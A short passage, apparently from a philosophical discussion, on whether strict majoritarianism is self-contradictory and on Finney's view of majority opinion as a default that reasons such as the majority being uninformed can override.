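A strict majoritarian, who follows the majority on every question, faces a contradiction. Finney avoids it by proposing majority opinion only as a default, but he then has to say which reasons are strong enough to override that default. "They are uninformed" could be one of them, if Ana can support it with something like the file.
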